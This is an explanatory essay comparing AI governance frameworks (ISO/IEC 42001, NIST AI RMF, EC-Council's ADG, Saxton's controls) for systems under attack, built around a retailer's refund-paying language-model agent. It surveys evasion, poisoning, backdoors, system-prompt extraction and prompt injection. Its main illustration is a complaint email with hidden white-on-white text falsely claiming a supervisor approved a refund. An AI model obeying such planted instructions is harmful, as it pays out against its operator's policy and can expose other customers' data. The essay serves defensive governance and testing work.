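# AI governance frameworks for systems under attack: risk tiers, control owners, evidence and robustness standards

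## What controls, owners, risk tiers and evidence are, and how AI systems are attacked

An AI governance framework is a set of rules and routines an organisation follows to decide which AI systems to build or use, what precautions each one needs, and who is responsible for them. Companies write their own, standards bodies publish them for others to adopt, and legislators have put some into law. Frameworks vary greatly in length and in how binding they are, but most follow the same pattern. The organisation sorts its systems by how much harm they could do, chooses safeguards to match, makes someone responsible for each safeguard, and keeps records that let an outsider judge whether it works.

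Auditors and computer-security officers developed this pattern well before anyone applied it to AI. It handles accidents reasonably well, but deliberate attacks are harder to fit in, because researchers who study attacks on AI measure resistance with their own experiments, and the results are hard to translate into entries in a register of safeguards.

### A refund assistant and its controls

Consider a retailer that handles refund requests with a language model, a kind of AI that produces text in reply to text. The retailer rents access to the model from a vendor rather than training its own, and has set out its refund policy in a standing set of instructions called a system prompt. When a customer emails, software passes the email to the model with the system prompt. The model can use one tool to look up orders and another to issue refunds. It reads the complaint, checks the order against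 the policy, and then pays, declines or passes the case to staff. Only refunds above €200 need human approval, and the payment software enforces that limit whatever the model requests. Because the system acts through tools as well as writing text, people in the field call it an agent.

A control is a safeguard, technical or organisational, meant to lower a stated risk. In the glossary kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the shortest definition under *security control and privacy control* is "measure that is modifying risk". A longer one in the same entry, taken from the auditors' association ISACA, also covers policies, procedures and organisational structures. So the €200 ceiling is a control, and so is a rule that someone in finance reads a sample of refunds every Friday. The risk needs to be written down because otherwise nobody can tell whether the safeguard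 has failed.

The control owner is the person or role answerable for a control being in place and working, even if someone else does the work. For example, an engineer may have programmed the ceiling, but the head of customer service owns it. If a colleague raises it to €2,000 for the Christmas rush and forgets to lower it, the head of customer service has to explain why.

An organisation assigns a system to a risk tier, which determines how strict the system's controls are. A tool that drafts product descriptions for an editor to check would probably be in the retailer's lowest tier. The refund assistant is in a higher tier because it moves money and reads personal data. The retailer might test it before every release, but test the drafting tool once a year.

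Evidence is whatever lets someone other than the owner judge the control. For the ceiling, that could be the payment software's settings and a log of six months of refunds. The settings help show whether the control would work if carried out as described (design effectiveness), and the log helps show whether it operated over those months (operating effectiveness).

### One control from risk to evidence

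Pre-release attack testing, which practitioners often call red teaming, shows how a risk, control, owner and evidence fit together. The risk is that someone writes an email that makes the assistant pay a refund the policy does not allow. The control is a test before a new version goes live. Testers write hostile emails and record which ones cause a wrongful payment, and the version is not released until the owner accepts the result. The owner might be the manager responsible for the assistant. The evidence is a dated report giving the versions of the vendor's model and the retailer's instructions, the attacks tried, the ones that worked, what the retailer changed afterwards, and the manager's decision.

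This is complete on paper, but it can still go wrong. The testers may look for rude replies and never try to get money out of the system. The vendor may update the model a week later, so the report describes a system that is no longer running. And a report of no successes in 500 attempts doesn't show that other attempts would fail.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's own reference work on attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that last weakness: an evaluation captures a system's vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could achieve. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. They still consider testing worthwhile, because it can close off many routes and make an attack take more money or effort than an attacker is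 willing to spend. That is a real benefit when each successful fraud yields only €200, since few petty fraudsters will spend a month on an attack. But Vassilev and colleagues conclude that organisations which trust models in high-stakes settings may need measures beyond testing. The refund ceiling is a modest example, because it limits each payment even when the model has been fooled.

### The main attacks

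NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025 and remains the latest edition. It groups attacks partly by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security and correspond to the protections named in NIST's glossary entry for *security control*: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system. An attack on integrity makes the system serve the attacker's purpose, as when the assistant pays an unearned refund. An attack on confidentiality, which the AI literature usually classes as a privacy attack, extracts restricted information. Attackers of systems that generate text or images can have a further goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on what the system will produce.

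In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the model will misclassify, without changing the model itself. The standard example is a photograph altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but an image classifier identifies a different object. Researchers have also fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Attackers outside the laboratory tend to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Attackers also don't need access to the model's internals. Recent methods that only send queries and read the answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the retailer placed a fraud filter in front of the refund assistant,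 an email worded to get past the filter would be an evasion attack.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model learns something false or acquires a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that later makes the model behave as the attacker chooses. Some large training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, kept learning from its users, who poisoned it, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. Backdoors can survive both later fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) and safety training. This is a problem for the retailer, which has no part in the vendor's training and cannot check a model's parameters for flaws the way a programmer checks source code.

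Extraction attacks obtain training data, the model's parameters, its system prompt or the documents it can consult. With some models, a small fixed set of queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of the prompts in a test set. A fraudster might learn from the refund assistant which complaints the policy pays without question or, worse, what other customers ordered. Stealing the model is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a copy can look for weaknesses in private.

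Prompt injection is the attack that matters most for the refund assistant. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. A customer writes a plausible complaint about a kettle and adds, in white type on a white background, that a supervisor has already approved a €190 refund and that the order check is unnecessary. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. They call an injection direct when it comes from the system's main user and indirect when a third party plants it in material the system consults. The kettle complaint is direct if one counts the customer as the user. If an outside seller on the retailer's site hid instructions in a product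 note that the order lookup returns, the injection would be indirect, and an innocent customer might lose out. Developers have tried training models to rank sources by trust, screening inputs with a second model and labelling untrusted text. None of these gave full protection as of March 2025, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some injections will get through.

The stage at which an attack happens affects who can defend against it. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, place data poisoning in training and prompt injection in deployed systems, and warn that a defence suited to one stage may be irrelevant at another. Cisco sells AI security products and so has an interest in listing many threats, but this point doesn't depend on how many there are. In the example, the vendor controls training and the retailer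 controls what the assistant may read and pay.

### How an attacker differs from an accident

Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary flaws, such as inaccuracy, out of their taxonomy of attacks. Ordinary flaws and attacks need separate treatment. Suppose the assistant wrongly pays a refund on one ordinary email in 1,000, and 1,000 emails arrive each day. The retailer loses about one refund a day, at most €200, and can budget for it as a shop budgets for breakages.

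An attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail. If each hostile email had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Once an email works, the attacker can send it from every available account, and the failure rate on those messages may be close to 100% rather than 1 in 1,000. At €200 per account, 500 accounts would cost the retailer €100,000. The average error rate, even though measured correctly on ordinary customers, would not have predicted this loss.

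Assuming independence is also too optimistic, because attackers learn from refusals and adapt to whatever defence they meet. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences with attacks designed to defeat them. A survey of AI governance, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), likewise finds that defences tuned to fixed attacks often degrade against adaptive or unseen ones. A filter that passed last year's tests may therefore no longer work, since attackers may have been practising on it.

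An attacker's effort depends on who they are and what they stand to gain, so security work starts with a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's aims, knowledge, access and budget. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers ranging from hobbyists with few resources, through committed activists and organised crime, to states with nearly unlimited means, which are unlikely to target the refund assistant.

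### "Adversarial governance" has no settled meaning

Several literatures use the phrase, or a similar one, for different things. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organisations that run themselves by online voting, uses it for attempts to exploit voting power and procedural rules. Cioffi's *Adversarialism versus legalism* (2009) discusses "adversarial legalism" in company law, in the context of shareholder litigation. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) does deal with AI, but its adversaries are the regulated companies. It argues that firms will try to game a certificate once it opens a market, and that most proposals for governing AI wrongly assume good faith.

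*Beyond Training* (2026) covers both sorts of adversary. It finds that most writing on the governance of AI systems in operation assumes a cooperative deployer. It sorts adversaries by three levels of resources and four positions (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner), which gives twelve combinations. The chapter "Governing agentic AI under adversarial pressure" in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is closest to the refund assistant case. It attributes many of the most serious risks to a system's access to tools, data and authority. For example, the vendor's model would be unlikely to cost the retailer €200 if it had no payment tool.

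From here on, adversarial governance means governing AI systems that people may attack. The attacker is usually someone outside the organisation, such as a customer. A company overstating results in its own test reports is a different problem, though readers of those reports have to keep it in mind.

### Where the pattern comes from, and four views of it

The concepts of control owners and evidence owe much to financial audit. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their responsibility for internal controls, and required management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. An auditor checking whether a manager approves large invoices pulls a sample of them and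 looks for the approvals, rather than taking the manager's word for it.

Information security developed the same practices for computer systems. NIST defines an *information owner* as an official responsible for establishing the controls over particular information. Its entry *Common Security Control* covers both ownership and evidence, since an organisation can assign a shared control to a responsible official and use the results of the control's assessment to support a system's certification. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US agency for health emergencies, briefly mentions tiers in the form of low, moderate and high "baselines" of recommended controls. Breier and colleagues repeat an older list of what a reviewer should check: that the control is present, that it operates without errors, that it serves the goals of the security policy, and that people follow the procedures.

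They add that the general security frameworks predate attacks on machine learning, so their designers did not take such attacks into account. People who accept the pattern disagree about how to specify it for AI systems under attack, and four views recur. The first is that an organisation should govern AI through a management system, meaning policies, roles, processes and reviews that an auditor can certify. The second is that governance should focus on individual controls, each of which needs a named owner and a named piece of evidence. The third is that the law should fix the tiers and duties, because companies left to themselves will choose convenient ones. The fourth is that governance should rest on measured resistance to attack, so that a system's standing depends on how well it withstands capable attackers.

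## The view that an organisation should be governed through a management system

Supporters of management systems think a standard should set out how an organisation deals with risk but let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. On this view, the retailer must assess the dangers of its refund assistant, make people responsible for them, run tests, keep records and review the results, but it can decide for itself how many successful attacks are too many.

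The main argument for this view is that attacks change faster than rules. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a new draft of the attack taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues had published twenty months earlier, adding a separate index of attacks on agents. If a law had copied the 2025 edition as its list of attacks to test for, legislators would already have to consider amending it. In June NIST (2026) had announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. A duty to keep reviewing one's defences fits that model better than a list of approved defences does. The ways organisations use AI also change quickly. The retailer's assistant may have started by drafting replies for staff to send, and only later been given the tool that pays refunds.

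Organisations also differ in what they can tolerate. Suppose one hostile message in fifty gets past the vendor's model. Each one that does costs the retailer at most €200. If a hospital used the same model to sort referral letters by urgency, hidden instructions that worked equally often could move sick patients down the queue. A single pass mark would be too strict for the retailer or too lax for the hospital.

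This is a good argument against one threshold for everybody, but a weaker one for letting each organisation choose its own, because the organisation pays for the precautions and other people may bear some of the harm.

### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, is the leading standard for managing AI in this way. ISO and IEC are international bodies that write voluntary standards through committees of national members. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, so both the vendor and the retailer can.

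The first three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, have the same layout. All three standards follow the plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organisation decides what to do, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. In ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 4 to 7 roughly correspond to planning, clause 8 to doing, clause 9 to checking and clause 10 to correcting.

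Under clause 4, the retailer works out its role (it uses a model that somebody else built), who has a stake in its AI, and which parts of the business the management system will cover. It writes down this scope, which matters because a retailer could include its warehouse forecasting and leave out customer service.

Clause 5 concerns leadership. Top management adopts an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibilities. These responsibilities must include making sure that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting to top management on how the system is performing.

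Clause 6 contains most of the substance. The retailer first sets risk criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". For each risk, it then estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and society and, where applicable, the "realistic likelihood". It compares the results with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. The method has to be consistent enough that assessments from different years can be compared. For prompt injection, the consequence is fairly easy to estimate because each payment is capped at €200. The likelihood is much harder to estimate because records of ordinary mistakes are of little use in predicting what an attacker will do.

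The same clause also requires a process for AI system impact assessment, which is limited to consequences for people and society. The assessment covers "foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, so it should include attacks. For the refund assistant, the retailer would have to consider the harm to a customer whose order history leaks to a stranger, even if the leak costs the retailer nothing.

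In the next step, risk treatment, the retailer decides what to do about each risk, determines which controls it needs and checks them against a reference list in Annex A for any it has missed. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

Clause 7 covers money, competent staff, communication and documents. Under clause 8, the retailer carries out its plans and repeats the risk assessment at intervals and when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews.

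Clause 10 covers correcting failures, and the standard defines a corrective action as one that removes the cause and prevents a recurrence. Suppose the Friday sample of refunds turns up the kettle complaint, with its hidden instruction to skip the order check. Besides recovering the €190, the retailer would have to find out why an email could switch off the check. It might then move the check into the payment software, where no email can reach it. An organisation that actually works like this will get harder to attack over time, which is probably the best practical reason to have a management system.

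### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives in Annex A. An online index of the standard, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, lists the nine headings as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. The life-cycle and third-party headings probably matter most for the refund assistant, since the retailer has to look after a system whose central part belongs to a vendor. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls. Two further annexes, which are only informative, list possible objectives and sources of risk and discuss use in particular sectors.

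An organisation has to consider all 38 controls but can choose which to adopt. It must record its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives a reason for each inclusion and exclusion. It can exclude a control if, for example, the risk assessment found no need for it, and it can add controls of its own. The retailer might adopt the control on defining roles, leave out controls on acquiring training data because the vendor does the training, and add its €200 refund ceiling.

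The statement must also reflect every risk the organisation has identified and the controls it has set against each, so it is the most useful single document for an outsider. If the retailer has identified prompt injection as a risk, the reader can see which controls it has set against it. If prompt injection is missing, an auditor can ask whether nobody thought of it or somebody decided it did not count as a risk.

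### Certification and surveillance

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate, but many want one to show to customers. They hire a certification body, preferably an accredited one, meaning that an accreditation body has checked its competence. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, divides the first audit into two stages. The auditors first review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They then check what it does in practice by interviewing staff and sampling records. At the retailer, they might pick a few entries from the Statement of Applicability and ask to see each control at work. They record any unmet requirement as a nonconformity, and the organisation must correct any serious ones before it gets the certificate.

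A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Dhiman. A surveillance audit is usually smaller than the initial audit. The auditors take a further sample and check, among other things, that the organisation has dealt with earlier nonconformities and still runs its internal audits and management reviews. Renewing the certificate requires a fuller audit.

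ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, so that they have the competence to judge organisations that develop or use AI. ISO and IEC published it in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers had no published international rules of this kind before then, so an early ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may deserve more scrutiny than a recent one.

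CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO/IEC's text of the standard without changes on 13 March 2026, and national standards bodies from Portugal to Türkiye had until September to adopt it. CEN's approval alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. European committees drafted a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management that the Act requires.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

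The American counterpart, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is looser. It is voluntary, has no certificate, and describes outcomes that an organisation should reach without prescribing how. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 of these outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. They are not meant as a checklist, and an organisation may select among them according to its resources.

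The Govern function covers policies, responsibilities, an inventory of AI systems and dealings with suppliers. Responsibilities for AI risk should be documented and "clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization". Executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI, so at the retailer an executive, not an engineer, should decide whether some fraud is tolerable.

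Mapping a system means establishing its purpose, whom it affects and what it is made of, including parts from other companies. The full text of one outcome under this function is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." After mapping, the retailer should know enough to decide whether to have a refund assistant.

Measure is the function closest to attack testing. NIST wants organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. The outcome that covers attacks is that "AI system security and resilience" should be "evaluated and documented". Independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, should take part in regular assessments. The organisation should also record any risk it cannot measure, such as when a retailer does not know how many fraudsters to expect.

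Under Manage, the organisation acts on the results by deciding whether to go ahead, dealing with the most important risks first, and preparing for incidents. NIST also wants it to decide who may switch off a system that does not work as intended. For example, if the assistant starts issuing large numbers of refunds on a Saturday night, the person on duty should already know whether they may stop it.

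The 2023 text mentions adversarial examples, data poisoning, and the theft of models and training data, but not prompt injection. NIST covered prompt injection in a July 2024 supplement on generative AI, which by Dhiman's count has twelve areas of risk and more than two hundred suggested actions.

NIST had planned to formally review the framework by 2028 at the latest, but is already revising it. According to NIST's summary, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This would presumably affect the outcome that calls for a demographically diverse team to inform decisions, but it has no obvious bearing on attacks.

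No replacement for the framework seems to have appeared by late 2026. NIST's AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework under its old name after an update on 30 September 2026. On 10 November, Saxton (2026) was still matching controls to the original version's 72 outcomes in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*. NIST has meanwhile been adding supplements, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for one on critical infrastructure.

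This history gives the process view some support. The framework predates most assistants that pay out money, yet the retailer can still use nearly all of it, while the taxonomy of attacks is already being redrafted. A critic would answer that the framework has remained usable because it commits its users to little.

### What the two documents leave to the organisation

Neither document contains risk tiers. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the retailer to determine levels of risk but lets it choose the scale. NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It does suggest that systems that deal directly with people or learn from personal data may deserve attention first, and that an organisation should halt a system whose risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring. The refund assistant would rank fairly high on this guidance, since it deals with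 customers and affects their money, but the retailer decides how high and what follows from the ranking. NIST also leaves the "precise threshold values" for its measurements to human judgment.

Both documents are firmer about responsibility, though mostly at the level of the whole organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign roles and designated managers to accept the remaining risk. NIST calls for clear roles and accountable executives. But neither requires a named owner for each control. The retailer could appoint a head of AI governance, document everyone's duties and still have no specific person responsible for the €200 ceiling.

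*AI Governance Framework Adoption in Cloud-Native AI Systems* (Koneru, 2026) recommends basing governance on ISO/IEC 42001 and using the NIST framework to assess risks. It adds a RACI chart, which records who does each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform, along with numerical indicators of whether the controls work. These additions are sensible, and a company that followed only the two documents might never make them.

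The most serious gap in dealing with attackers is the treatment of evidence. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must keep many records, including records of how it assesses and treats risks. But the standard defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved", so effectiveness is measured against the organisation's own plan. If the retailer planned to send its assistant 50 hostile emails a year, sent them and recorded the results, it has evidence that it carried out its plan, but a fraudster may send 3,000. According to a note to the standard's definition of a control, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", and the organisation has to find out for itself when they don't.

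NIST covers testing in more detail. Its outcomes include documenting the test sets, metrics and tools, and regularly assessing whether existing controls are effective. But they do not specify how skilled the retailer's testers should be, how many attempts they should make, or what result should stop a release.

### Certified organisations with easily attacked systems

Suppose the retailer gets its certificate. Its criteria accept wrongful refunds of up to €2,000 a month, none of its testers' 50 emails worked, and a manager has accepted the remaining risk in writing. A month later a fraudster sends an email that does work from 500 accounts, and the retailer loses up to €100,000. The auditors need not have made a mistake, because they checked that the retailer had criteria, ran its tests and recorded its decisions, and it had.

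Critics consider this result damning. Defenders of the standard reply that the certificate was never a claim about the refund assistant. Dhiman likewise describes ISO/IEC 42001 as governing an organisation's processes, not the placing of a particular system on the market. The standard's introduction claims only that an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". Defenders can add that a certificate for a single system would lose much of its value the next time the vendor updated the model. If the vendor disclosed the update, a company with working procedures would at least reassess the assistant.

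The reply is correct, but it means an insurer cannot learn from the certificate how easily someone could fool the assistant. The certificate may not even cover the assistant, because the retailer chose the scope of its own management system. So the insurer should at least read the scope and the Statement of Applicability, and ask for the latest attack test results.

The reply also depends on people reading certificates as narrowly as the standard's defenders do, which lawmakers have not always done. Dhiman reports that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as a basis for a defence against legal claims, until the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. It may be fair to give a company legal credit for careful management, but that credit does not assure customers that the company's systems resist attack.

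A management system can also respond too slowly to an attack. It improves by finding failures and removing their causes, which works well against faults that cost a little each week. But a fraudster who has found an email that works can do most of the damage before the first review. If the retailer samples its refunds only on Fridays, an attack that starts on a Saturday could run for six days before the next check. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer decides whether weekly sampling is often enough.

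## The view that each control needs a named owner and a named piece of evidence

When a standard leaves a decision to the retailer, somebody at the retailer still has to make it. The engineers who built the refund assistant may think checking a weekly sample of refunds is enough. The fraud team may want a daily check, and the finance director may not know that a decision is needed. Supporters of naming an owner and a piece of evidence for every control think governance often fails at this point. An organisation can assess its risks properly and write sensible policies, but an attack can still get through because no particular person had to test for it or sign off the result.

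EC-Council's *AI Security and Governance Framework*, a white paper from a company that trains and certifies security staff, makes this complaint most bluntly. According to EC-Council, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework set out what organisations should consider, but not "who decides, who builds, who breaks, who signs", or what evidence they should have ready for a regulator.

Others have reached a similar view. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), who work for the AI governance company Credo AI, object that high-level standards lack concrete guidance on implementation. They propose a single set of controls for both risk management and legal compliance. Saxton (2026), in *A blueprint has to choose*, remarks that people usually sum up the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as the law, the framework and the standard, which doesn't tell an organisation what to do with them. OWASP's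 *General controls*, a guide from a non-profit security community, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not discuss continuous validation or model versioning. The retailer would need both when the vendor updates its model a week after a test.

EC-Council sells training, Credo AI sells software and Saxton advises clients, so all of them benefit if companies think the general frameworks are not enough. But the complaint is fair, at least about the ownership of individual controls.

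### Three functions and a council

EC-Council's answer is the Adopt, Defend, Govern framework. Its online edition, *ADG* (2026), is a working draft from April 2026. The basic rule is that Adopt builds and operates a system, Defend tries to break it and protects it, and Govern authorises and oversees it. At the retailer, the product owner and engineers would belong to Adopt, the attack testers and incident staff to Defend, and the lawyers, risk officers and approving executive to Govern.

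Attack testing shows why these roles should be separate. A product owner who has promised to launch before Christmas has a reason to accept weak tests, so someone else should judge whether 50 hostile emails were a hard enough test. Testers who report to that product owner also have a reason to stop early.

Separate functions will sometimes disagree. Suppose the testers find that one hostile email in 200 gets a refund, and the product owner replies that the likely losses are smaller than the wages the assistant saves. They take the matter to Govern, where an AI Governance Council with members from all three functions settles it. The council also sets the thresholds for release. EC-Council says other frameworks generally lack this part.

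Microsoft's security benchmark for AI also separates model developers from security reviewers and deployment staff, and calls for the business owner to sign before release, so neither idea is new with EC-Council. EC-Council adds a standing council for cases where the security reviewer objects and the business owner wants to sign anyway. But it gives no rule for how the council votes, and in a company where the most senior people are in Adopt, they may usually win.

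The council also keeps an exception register, which lists every departure from the rules with a justification, an acceptance of the risk and an expiry date. This would deal with the refund ceiling that nobody lowered after the Christmas rush, because its entry would have expired on, say, 2 January. EC-Council recommends counting the exceptions still open after their expiry date, so a routine count would include the forgotten ceiling.

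### Autonomy tiers

ADG sorts systems into three tiers by how much they do without a person:

- **Assistive** systems recommend or draft, and a person reviews the output. The retailer's tool for product descriptions is one.
- **Conditional** systems act within limits that someone approved beforehand. They need a written statement of what they may do, guardrails, audit logs, a kill switch, thresholds for exceptions and monitoring for bias.
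- **Autonomous** systems pursue goals over several steps with limited or delayed human review. They need formal approval, close monitoring, automatic cut-outs, regular governance reviews, a fairness evaluation and "forensic replay", the ability to reconstruct what the system read and did.

The refund assistant's €200 limit makes it look conditional, but the retailer could just as well call it autonomous if the only human review is the delayed Friday sample. The classification matters because EC-Council lists automatic cut-outs as a minimum for autonomous systems but not for conditional ones. If a fraudster used 500 accounts in one hour, a cut-out that stopped payments after 30 refunds in an hour would keep the loss to €6,000, rather than €100,000.

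The tiers also help decide which of nine "overlays" (extra requirements for particular kinds of system) apply. The overlay for hardening agents is compulsory for conditional and autonomous systems. It includes a dry-run mode, an emergency stop, and filters that check the model's request before a tool runs and its reply before anyone receives it.

### The controls and their evidence

ADG centres on twelve minimum controls, numbered MC-1 to MC-12, each with a stated form of evidence. Four cover an inventory of systems, a policy on what information a system may read, periodic reviews, and fairness. The other eight relate more directly to attacks.

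| Control | What the organisation must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MC-2 Risk classification | Classify each system by the sensitivity of its data, autonomy, exposure to outsiders, potential harm and importance to the business | A documented classification for each system, using a standard taxonomy |
| MC-3 Separation of duties | Keep deployment, security validation and approval in separate functions | A RACI chart for each system; no single function holds all three roles |
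| MC-4 Pre-production evaluation | Test quality, safety, security, fairness and failure modes before any deployment | A signed evaluation report on all four classes of harm |
| MC-5 Change control | Put changes to prompts, tools, models and retrieval sources through a governed process | A change log with approvals; no uncontrolled changes in production |
| MC-7 Tool register | Register every tool, with a level of trust and rules for its use | A published register with a risk assessment and approval status for each tool |
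| MC-8 Runtime monitoring | Watch the live system for abuse, drift, leaks and unsafe actions | Active monitoring with alert thresholds and agreed response times |
| MC-9 Incident response | Maintain procedures specific to AI that capture replayable evidence | A written playbook and at least one tabletop exercise a year |
| MC-12 Shared responsibility | Document who answers for what when a vendor supplies the AI | A signed responsibility matrix and records of checks on the vendor |

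In EC-Council's example, which is similar to the running example, a company lets a customer-support assistant process refunds. The refund tool then needs an entry in the register, a level of trust and an audit log. The retailer could record the €200 ceiling in the same entry so that anyone reviewing the tool would see the intended limit.

MC-12 matters because the retailer rents its model. EC-Council divides an AI system into nine "surfaces" and allocates them between vendor and customer. A company that rents a model through an API is responsible for seven, including the prompts, tools and monitoring. The vendor is responsible for training the model, and the two share responsibility for governing it. EC-Council tells customers to evaluate the vendor's safety controls themselves and to get contract clauses on model changes. Without those clauses, the vendor could change the model with no entry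 in the retailer's change log, and MC-5 would still appear to be in order.

ADG is more exact about evidence than about owners. It requires a named owner for each system but leaves the organisation to assign owners for individual controls in the RACI chart. Some other lists of controls help identify an owner. Google's Secure AI Framework marks each control as one that the model's creator, the company using the model, or both can implement, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix of 247 control objectives includes ownership models.

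### What the signed report leaves open

MC-4, the control closest to the attack test described at the start, requires a signed report on four classes of harm, which EC-Council calls technical, operational, societal and systemic. Neither MC-4 nor the rest of the white paper specifies a set of attacks, a number of attempts or a pass mark.

The online edition goes a little further and says testers should draw on MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of more than 80 techniques for attacking AI, and on OWASP's lists of the ten main risks for language models and for agents. This would at least stop a team from testing only for rude replies. But a list of attack types doesn't set how many tests to run, so the retailer could meet a requirement to try prompt injection with 50 emails or 5,000.

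ADG gives no pass mark and no help in choosing one, but it makes the council responsible for setting the thresholds. This is an improvement on ISO/IEC 42001, under which the threshold could sit in a risk policy with no known author. If the council accepts one successful attack in 50, its members can expect to explain that decision after a fraud.

EC-Council also seems too optimistic about how easily attacks can be noticed. It classes prompt injection among the harms that are easy to detect, and lists the tool register, monitoring and incident response as the controls that detect it. But the kettle complaint hides its instruction, so staff would see an ordinary email and the payment log would show an ordinary refund. Monitoring would have trouble catching the first copy of the email, though it might catch the five-hundredth.

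The measurements have the same gap. EC-Council wants organisations to show that their controls are "demonstrably effective", and it proposes three groups of figures. The group headed control effectiveness mostly measures coverage, such as the percentage of systems with a completed risk classification, a RACI chart or active monitoring. The retailer could report 100% on every coverage figure and still suffer the fraud. The outcome figures are more useful against an attacker because they include the average time to detect and to contain an incident, but none of the groups includes the share of attacks that succeed.

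Timing is another weakness. ADG forbids deployment before testing, but its 24-month rollout plan schedules adversarial testing for months three to nine and continuous testing for months 15 to 24. This is no problem for a new product, but a company whose assistant already pays refunds could follow the plan and wait half a year for its first attack test.

EC-Council has a commercial interest in the framework. In February 2026 it launched a set of AI credentials, with one flagship qualification for each of the three functions, and the working draft of ADG followed in April. EC-Council maintains that the credentials follow from the framework and are not the reason for it. It also suggests that certified staff give a company evidence that auditors and regulators can accept. That claim is open to question, because a certificate shows that a tester passed an exam, while an auditor asking about the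 refund assistant needs to know what happened when somebody attacked it.

Calling ADG "field-tested" also overstates the evidence. EC-Council bases the claim on comments from an advisory board with members from companies such as Microsoft, Citi and Salesforce, and reports no results from any organisation that has used the framework. These problems are not a reason to reject separation of duties, which auditors relied on long before ADG existed.

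### Saxton's 93 controls

Saxton's *AI Adoption Controls Framework* is free to use and much longer, with 93 controls in 11 domains ranging from strategy to workplace culture. Each control has an objective, assessment questions, the evidence an assessor would expect and one accountable role. There are eight roles, from the executive sponsor to the risk lead, and one person in a small organisation may hold several. The framework is stricter than ADG on ownership because it assigns a role to every control, so the retailer only has to decide who fills each role.

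An organisation scores each control against five levels. At Level 3, which Saxton treats as the foundation for everyone, it has documented the practice, given it an owner and applied it throughout. At Level 4 it also measures the practice, gets assurance that it works and catches exceptions. For example, the retailer would attack-test every assistant it runs at Level 3, but wouldn't have to find out whether the tests are any good until Level 4, although separate controls already cover the monitoring of live systems. An organisation may aim below Level 3 if it records a reason, an approver and a review date, much as in EC-Council's exception register.

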